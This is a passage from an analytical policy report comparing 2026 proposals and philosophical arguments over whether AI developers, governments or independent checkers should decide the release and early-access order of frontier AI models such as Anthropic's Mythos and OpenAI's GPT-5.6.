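Anthropic had a lot to gain from such a rule after June, but it had suggested the idea before the order. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on the company's policy proposals on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) listed court enforcement as one of several possible limits on a government agency. In emergencies, the agency could act first, but its measures would end after a set period if no court upheld them. The October draft, as Politico described it, had no emergency exception.

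Another of the framework's options, "cabined discretion", would forbid the agency to act on its own view of a model's risk. It could act only in certain cases, such as when a developer had skipped a required evaluation, or when the developer's or the evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But the agency could do nothing about a danger that the NSA had found if both the developer and the evaluator had missed it.

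Amodei has asked for broader government powers than his company's draft contains. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. In a November essay, quoted in Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), he proposed letting the government block training and internal use, as well as releases, if they posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". He also asked for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

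An unacceptable risk could be much smaller or more distant than an imminent billion-dollar disaster. The two proposals also differ on state laws. The October draft would override some, including some in California. In the November essay, as quoted by thezvi, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. The draft may reflect what Anthropic thought Congress would pass more than what Amodei, its chief executive, thinks is needed.

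OpenAI has proposed a weaker role for outsiders. Khan points out that the evaluator in its plan could not block a release.

### The Senate draft and the Atlantic Council's plan

Three senators have been negotiating a bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask for proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test models. The government could also block certain unsafe models, and the developer could challenge a block in federal court.

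When *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks on 14 September, the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). It is therefore impossible to tell how long a block could last or what a developer would have to prove to overturn it.

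The Atlantic Council made its proposals in July in response to the order against Anthropic. It wants the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how to tell a bug the developer can patch from a national emergency, along with how much notice developers get and how they can appeal. CAISI would review models, and the department's export control bureau could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. The finding would go to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours, and any restriction would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

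A written finding would have shown Congress what CAISI had concluded about Fable 5 in June, which is still disputed. But the Atlantic Council would also require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm". Read literally, that requirement would stop officials from acting until attackers had used the model to hurt people, which is too late for the worst dangers. The FRONTIER Act's standard of imminent risk seems better on this point.

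### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Who decides | Standard | How fast | If the government does nothing | Are the reasons public? | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Breach of the developer's duties, or a serious systemic risk | No deadline | The model stays on sale | The developer receives them | EU courts |
| China's interim measures (in force) | Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessment, mostly of content | No deadline | The public launch waits | Only a list of accepted services | No special appeal |
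| American AI Security Act (introduced) | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats | 30 days, plus up to 30 | The developer can release the model | Unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, part of the Great American AI Act (introduced) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | At once | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | Yes for final orders, with redactions | The department, then a federal court in Washington |
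| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or badly hurt | Evaluators report within 72 hours | The model stays available | Unclear | Presumably a higher court |
| Senate draft (no published text) | Undecided | Duty of care; unsafe models | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Federal court |
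| Amodei's November principles (outline) | The government, after testing | Unacceptable risk to the public | Unspecified | Unspecified | No "secretive" decisions | Unspecified |
| Atlantic Council's plan (proposal) | Commerce Department, on CAISI's finding | Published criteria and broad, ongoing harm | After a published notice period | Orders expire after 30 days | The criteria are; findings go to Congress | An appeal process to be published |

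### Who gets the model first

Most of these rules determine whether a developer may release a model, but not who gets it first. If the Commission finds nothing wrong with a model, Anthropic can offer it to one French bank and refuse another. A Chinese company with an accepted filing can also choose its first customers. The American AI Security Act gives the NSA first access, but MeriTalk reports no rule about who gets access next.

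The FRONTIER Act goes further, because an emergency order can apply to "particular persons or categories of persons". The secretary could therefore control who gets access, either by shutting out all foreign nationals, as Lutnick did, or by allowing only organisations on a list. The bill contains no rule for choosing between two similar hospitals. Only the developer could ask for a hearing, so a hospital left off the list would depend on the developer to request one.

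The bill would also make large developers publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether to release a model. The framework would not have to explain how they decide who gets access to the model. Congress could fix this by adding one item to the framework's required contents.

High thresholds leave developers with most of the decisions about early access. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below the critical level for cyber capability, so a power to stop imminent catastrophes would probably not have applied to it. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, OpenAI could have launched the model in June to everyone or to any 20 customers of its choice.

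### Regulatory capture, delay and weak rules

Critics of these laws often warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. It also argues that the fears OpenAI had about GPT-2 when Amodei was its research director now look exaggerated.

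The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the complaint about costs, because it requires assessments by licensed outside organisations only for developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI within three years. A small competitor would be exempt from that requirement, although it could still receive an emergency order if it had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The exaggerated earlier warning about GPT-2 is a good reason to require written evidence before the government stops a model, and several of these proposals would do so.

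Developers could also capture the evaluators. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay them as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's framework calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Thezvi supports audits and testing but doubts that they would be effective, because a developer that wanted to could produce a harmless-looking risk report.

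Regulation can also delay useful models, and the review may be poor. Amodei concedes in his June essay that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that people may not understand a technology's harms until it is too late to manage them easily. Fixed deadlines limit the delay, but poor review is harder to prevent because a law written for today's models can soon be out of date.

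The FRONTIER Act has a similar flaw because it would let the government raise, but not lower, the amount of computing that brings a model under the bill. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, as Anthropic's framework suggests they might, the bill would not cover those models until Congress amended it. The bill would also take time to work because large developers would have at least a year to publish their first frameworks.

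Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. A narrower criticism is that the thresholds overlook damage spread across many small attacks. If criminals used a model to attack 200 hospitals separately and each hospital lost $10 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the FRONTIER Act's limit. Officials could argue that the attacks were one incident, but a court might not agree.

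Mandatory powers could also make developers more secretive. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to restrictions, and it wants review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer. A legal duty to hand over the model, as in the American AI Security Act, would address this more directly, though developers could still keep quiet about a problem that the NSA had failed to find.

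### What could pass

None of the American bills had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so Gottheimer, Trahan and their colleagues would have to reintroduce theirs. When the Democrats take over the Senate, Thune will also lose control of its agenda and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee.

President Trump is the larger obstacle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says his administration has consistently steered AI policy towards deregulation. In September, he told reporters that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that Republicans might now cooperate because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing. Steven Cohen of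 Columbia University thought a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin estimates that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to avoid being blocked, but that overriding a veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, would be much harder. Wiblin suggests starting with measures that already have bipartisan support, such as protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents to Congress, and attaching others to bills that Congress has to pass. Incident reports would help lawmakers judge whether a model was dangerous, but would not determine who may delay its release.

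## The arguments over who should decide

Any law on releasing frontier models has to give someone the final say. People who agree that the June order went badly still disagree about who that should be, and most rely on one or more of four arguments.

### Developers, because they know the model and own it

1. A developer knows more about its model's dangers than anyone else does.
2. Whoever knows most about a danger should decide who may use the thing that causes it.
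3. The developer also owns the model, and owners may choose whom to serve.
4. Therefore, developers should decide the release sequence.

One position is that the developer should decide. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* describes Project Glasswing as built on this position, with Anthropic making the decision. The White House official who responded to CNBC in July agreed, at least in public. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) calls the position "frontier-provider sovereignty" and accepts it only for deciding whether to release a dangerous capability. Wang names Amodei as its clearest advocate, which is odd, because the essay Wang cites calls for a government power to block releases. Hardly anyone defends developer control without limits, and Anthropic itself writes that AI companies "shouldn't be the only ones deciding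 whether their systems are safe".

Developers usually see a new capability first, but they may misjudge whom it endangers. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay written with David Lie, Schneier (2026) points out that Mythos Preview probably did worst on software unlike its training data, such as the programs inside medical devices or a regional bank's own systems. An attacker who knew those systems well could make up for the model's weakness, and Anthropic's engineers lack the specialist knowledge to check such software. A developer could consult specialists, but it would then depend on them to tell it who most needed protection.

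Knowing the most does not always give someone the right to decide, as Wang's own examples show. Suppose a hospital's AI agent is about to send patient files to an outside company. The developer may understand better than the hospital how the agent can fail, but only the hospital knows whether that company may receive the files, and the hospital will have to answer for a mistake. Wang calls developer control over such decisions "authority without consequence" and would leave them to the organisation using the model. (Wang admits being close to a system built on this idea, which may bias the comparison.)

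The same reasoning is also a problem for Wang's view that developers should control releases. A hospital that is attacked while waiting for Mythos suffers the consequences of a choice Anthropic made. A release does affect too many people for any one of them to decide, as Wang could reply, but that is a reason to find someone who can act for all of them, and a developer cannot easily claim to do that.

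In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) offers a counterexample to the premise about ownership. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps could work properly on most phones only through a Bluetooth system that Google and Apple had designed. The companies chose a version that protected privacy but could not support health officials' manual tracing. Lazar finds it deeply counterintuitive that owning the software gave them, rather than democratic health authorities, the right to make that trade-off for everyone.

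A developer could answer that declining to sell a model imposes no rule on anybody. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) leaves some room for this answer because it applies the strictest standards to the state, and to others only when the stakes are comparably high and they use their power to govern. An ordinary refusal to sell does not govern the customer, but drawing up a list that determines which critical systems get defended first comes much closer to governing, especially when no other supplier has an equivalent model.

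### Governments, because the public bears the danger

1. A release sequence distributes danger and protection among people who never agreed to it.
2. Only an institution that acts for those people has the right to distribute them.
3. A government is such an institution.
4. Therefore, governments should decide the release sequence.

Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, compared government to a referee and said that regulation "should never come from industry", according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Schneier and Lie agree that a for-profit company should not make such choices in a democratic society, though they do not ask for officials to take over at once. They expect regulation to take a long time and in the meantime want independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers.

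Companies routinely distribute protection. A firewall manufacturer chooses its first customers, and nobody thinks the company is governing everyone else. Anthropic's choice could be different under Lazar's view that power needs more justification when it affects people more strongly, covers more of their lives, or lets one person or company affect more people. A firewall manufacturer has competitors, whereas in April defenders could get Mythos Preview only through Anthropic. This argument weakens as comparable models spread, and by August a hospital with good engineers could have asked for GLM-5.3 instead.

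The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that a company's lack of a public mandate matters even if its list protects people well. Abiri gives the example of social media platforms, which let far more people publish and organise but still faced a backlash over why a few companies should set the rules for public speech. Meta responded with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews moderation decisions and gives reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta or its board having the power to make them.

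Abiri defines legitimacy by what people believe, so the backlash does not prove that people had good reason to object. Lazar's reason to object is that people do not govern themselves if a handful of executives set the terms on which they live, even if the terms are good. Lazar therefore asks what power is for, how it is used, and by whom. A private list that protects everyone well addresses only the first question.

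The weakest premise is that a government acts for the people affected. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, quotes a member of the Abundance Institute who warned that executive power to approve models was "ripe for abuse no matter the administration". Marcus, in *What Washington must do*, replies that governments will have to block unsafe models but must do so transparently and fairly, and he quotes Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute asking for much the same. Such rules could prevent a lot of favouritism if officials obeyed them, but they would not make the US government act for a hospital in Leeds, whose patients and staff generally can't vote in American elections.

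Officials also cannot claim to speak for the public just because they hold office. The argument is much stronger for rules that legislators have debated in public than for a private letter from a cabinet secretary, such as Lutnick's in June.

### Neither of them alone

1. Nobody should be the judge in their own case.
2. A developer has a stake in who gets its model.
3. A government has a stake in it too.
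4. Therefore, neither should decide without an independent check.

Amodei wrote in June that he worried AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and gave the East India Company as an example of a business that took on the powers of a state. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that neither side should have full control. She wants a government agency with enough technical skill to examine how companies build and test their models.

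A developer has a reason to be careful, since a disaster would ruin it too, and it might say that its interests therefore match the public's. But Toner points out that it also has strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so any test it must pass before a launch is likely to be rushed. She suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a release is near. Regular assessments would relieve the pressure of a launch date and cover models that a company uses only internally, but they would not address a developer's interest in choosing its own investors or best customers as early users.

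An episode in April suggests that a government's interests can differ from the public's, even though it has no shareholders. According to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing and the White House objected. It objected partly because of the risk of misuse, and partly because Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many organisations without slowing down the government's own use of the model. Federal agencies may have been using the model to protect the public, so the objection was not necessarily selfish. But the White House was weighing its own access against that of the organisations it wanted to keep out, so it could not be impartial.

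The rule against judging one's own case has a weakness, because anyone brought in to check a decision will also have interests. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no last checker, only the next one". They propose making checkers less dependent and any remaining dependence easier to see. Developers would pay into a common fund instead of paying their own evaluators, and the person with the power to stop a release would not report to the chief executive.

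The paper cites two failures as warnings. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, which paid it millions, and the American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, two of which crashed and killed 346 people. These cases show what can go wrong when a checker depends on the company it checks. They are weaker evidence that an independent checker would have succeeded. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for independent review.

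Joint decisions by a developer and a government also lack an independent check. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI wanted to launch soon and officials wanted some control over the launch, and both could succeed without anyone representing the hospitals left out. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose separating the ability to build a model, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and having each developer publish who holds these powers and who can override them.

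### Whoever can act in an emergency

1. A grave danger is close, and nobody with proper authority can deal with it in time.
2. Someone else can.
3. Preventing grave harm justifies acting without that authority until a proper decision is possible.
4. Therefore, whoever can act may do so for a limited time.

In a personal blog post, *The Mythos Paradox*, Van Roo argues that restricting access was the most responsible option Anthropic had in April, because it was in a legal fight with the government and had no established channel for handing over such a model. Van Roo still thinks a private company should not have been the one to decide. Officials made a similar case in June when they called the export controls a last resort.

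The obvious objection is that people can declare an emergency they helped create. According to Anthropic, officials knew when Fable 5 was coming out and had helped test it. Anthropic itself had time to plan while it was building Mythos Preview. This objection does not rule out acting, because a danger can be real whoever is to blame for the lack of preparation. But an emergency becomes a weaker excuse with each release. In April, Anthropic could reasonably say that it had no public procedure to follow, but by September it had had five months to ask outsiders to review how it chose its partners.

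More than one party may also be able to act, and they may want opposite things. On 12 June, officials could try to stop Fable 5 and Anthropic could keep it running. The emergency argument seems to favour the side that wants to stop because, as the order's defenders argued, a mistaken pause is easier to undo than a leaked exploit. But stopping a model also harms people, and Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold set too low would disrupt safe work.

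For the same reason, the argument supports a short pause much better than a detailed list of who may continue. In April, it was urgent to get Mythos Preview to people who maintained widely used software, but urgency alone could not justify the separate decision to choose a bank over a hospital.

Temporary powers also tend to last. Lutnick withdrew the June controls but kept the power to reimpose them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast appeal and a published record of anyone who overrode it. Without such limits, officials or developers could keep extending a "temporary" restriction indefinitely. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require a record of a supervisor's decisions not to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed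 in 2023.

### Four hard cases

Suppose Anthropic and the Commerce Department each draw up an early-access list, and both name the same 50 organisations in the same order. On the first day, it makes no difference to anyone's safety which list applies. But the list will change, and whoever wrote it will decide how. Lazar notes how easily a platform's intentions can change with its owner, as Twitter's did in 2022. A government's intentions can also change after an election, but voters have a say in that. So it matters who decides, mainly because of later changes to the list. It matters much less if a few people drew up the government's list in private, because the public had no more say in that list than in Anthropic's.

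The two lists would probably differ in practice. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) recounts that the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. That experiment concerned how a model should behave, and nobody has run a similar one on access. Still, it suggests that a public panel could help write the selection criteria and might choose differently from a company.

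Suppose a developer publishes its criteria for access to its model, applies them evenly and hears appeals, while government officials put companies on their own access list for supporting the president. Abiri's view implies that the developer's list still lacks public authority, however fair the procedure. But the officials have misused their authority, which the public did not give them to reward supporters. A hospital would have better reason to accept the developer's list than the officials'.

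It would be risky to conclude that developers should decide in general. A court or an election might correct the official list, but the hospital would have almost no remedy if the developer stopped being fair. Bias is also hard to prove, as the disagreement over the motive for the June order showed.

**A request the developer thinks is unlawful.** If officials ask OpenAI to drop a newspaper's security team from its list because the paper criticised the president, OpenAI should refuse, because complying would punish the newspaper on the government's behalf. If they instead ask it to withdraw a model because of a dangerous flaw, OpenAI may be right that no law lets them demand this. It may still have good reason to pause the model while it investigates, because other people would suffer if it were wrong about the flaw.

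An order differs from a request because a developer can comply with it and object at the same time. Anthropic did so on 12 June, when it switched off both models and published its disagreement. It also refused the Defense Department's demands over military use and won a preliminary injunction in California against its designation as a supply chain risk, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Abiri credits Anthropic for resisting but argues that the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". That is a good reason for Congress to settle the question. Until it does, a refusal may be the only way to get a court to examine what officials are demanding, because the developer may be the only party with both the evidence and the standing to sue.

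Suppose the government has 30 days to review a model and never replies. The developer could then release it under both the American AI Security Act and the OpenAI proposal that Khan analyses. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, an official could block a model indefinitely without giving a reason.

If the agency doesn't respond by the deadline, the legal obstacle to a release may disappear, but that doesn't show whether the model is safe. A developer whose own tests found a serious danger still has the same reason to wait. One compromise would let the developer expand access to vetted defenders after the deadline while holding back general release for a short, fixed period. The agency would have to disclose that it had missed the deadline and name the official responsible.

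### Three release sequences compared

The three main kinds of control in 2026 have mixed results on the eight questions for any controller. The last column covers the list of organisations that Lutnick approved on 26 June and the gradual return of other partners after he lifted the controls.

| Question | Mythos Preview in April (developer) | GPT-5.6 in June (request) | Mythos 5 after 26 June (order, then request) |
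|---|---|---|---|
| Right to decide? | Partly: ownership, but no public mandate | Partly: OpenAI's ownership; officials issued no order | Partly: a statute, on a disputed reading |
| Enough knowledge? | Partly: of the model more than of outsiders' needs | Unclear: officials published no findings | Unclear: officials published no evaluation |
| Criteria published first? | No: only broad categories, at launch | No | No |
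| Like cases treated alike? | Unclear | Unclear | Doubtful: foreign partners waited longer |
| Relevant reasons given? | Partly: for the restriction, not for each choice | Partly: by OpenAI, not by officials | Partly: for the controls, not for each choice |
| Appeal? | No | No | No |
| Outside body with consequences? | No: none covering access | Partly: Congress can question officials | Partly: Congress, and courts on narrow grounds |
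| Less harm than the alternatives? | Partly: many flaws found, far fewer fixed | Unclear: too short for most repairs | Unclear: officials and Anthropic dispute the danger |

None of the three gets a clear yes on any question. Adding up the answers would be misleading, because a hospital might care far more about being able to appeal than about which statute an official cited. Still, the April sequence has the best evidence of a benefit, and the two that involved officials did better on outside accountability, at least formally. The last column's score for treating like cases alike is debatable, because a partner's nationality has some bearing on espionage risk.

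### Defects of the case and defects of the controller

A defect belongs to a kind of controller, rather than to one case, if an honest and competent controller of that kind would still have it. By this test, the lack of published criteria belongs to the particular cases in all three columns. Anthropic told security professionals in October what they needed to submit, which showed that a developer can publish criteria. Officials could publish criteria too, and withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

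Either a developer or a government could also offer appeals. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that companies can create ways for the public to challenge their decisions, and describes these challenges as a check on error and exclusion. For example, a developer could let a hospital that was denied access appeal to a reviewer outside the company. This would cost money and take some time, but it would not require a new law.

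Other defects would remain even in a well-run company. Anthropic can consult the public carefully, but it cannot give itself the public's authority. It also cannot stop a competitor from releasing a similar model the next day. It will always have a commercial interest in who its customers are, although an outside reviewer could limit how much that interest affects who gets access.

Even a well-run government would answer to its own citizens first, so foreign hospitals would have to rely on treaties or its goodwill. It would probably also use the models it was restricting, although it could separate the officials who buy models from those who regulate them more easily than a company could separate access decisions from sales. Congress could reduce the government's dependence on developers for technical knowledge, as it stands in 2026, by paying for more experts.

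When a government controls access by request, the developer formally makes the decision, so a rejected hospital has no government order to challenge in court. Better officials could only partly fix this, by publishing each request and their reasons for it so that the hospital would at least know whom to blame.
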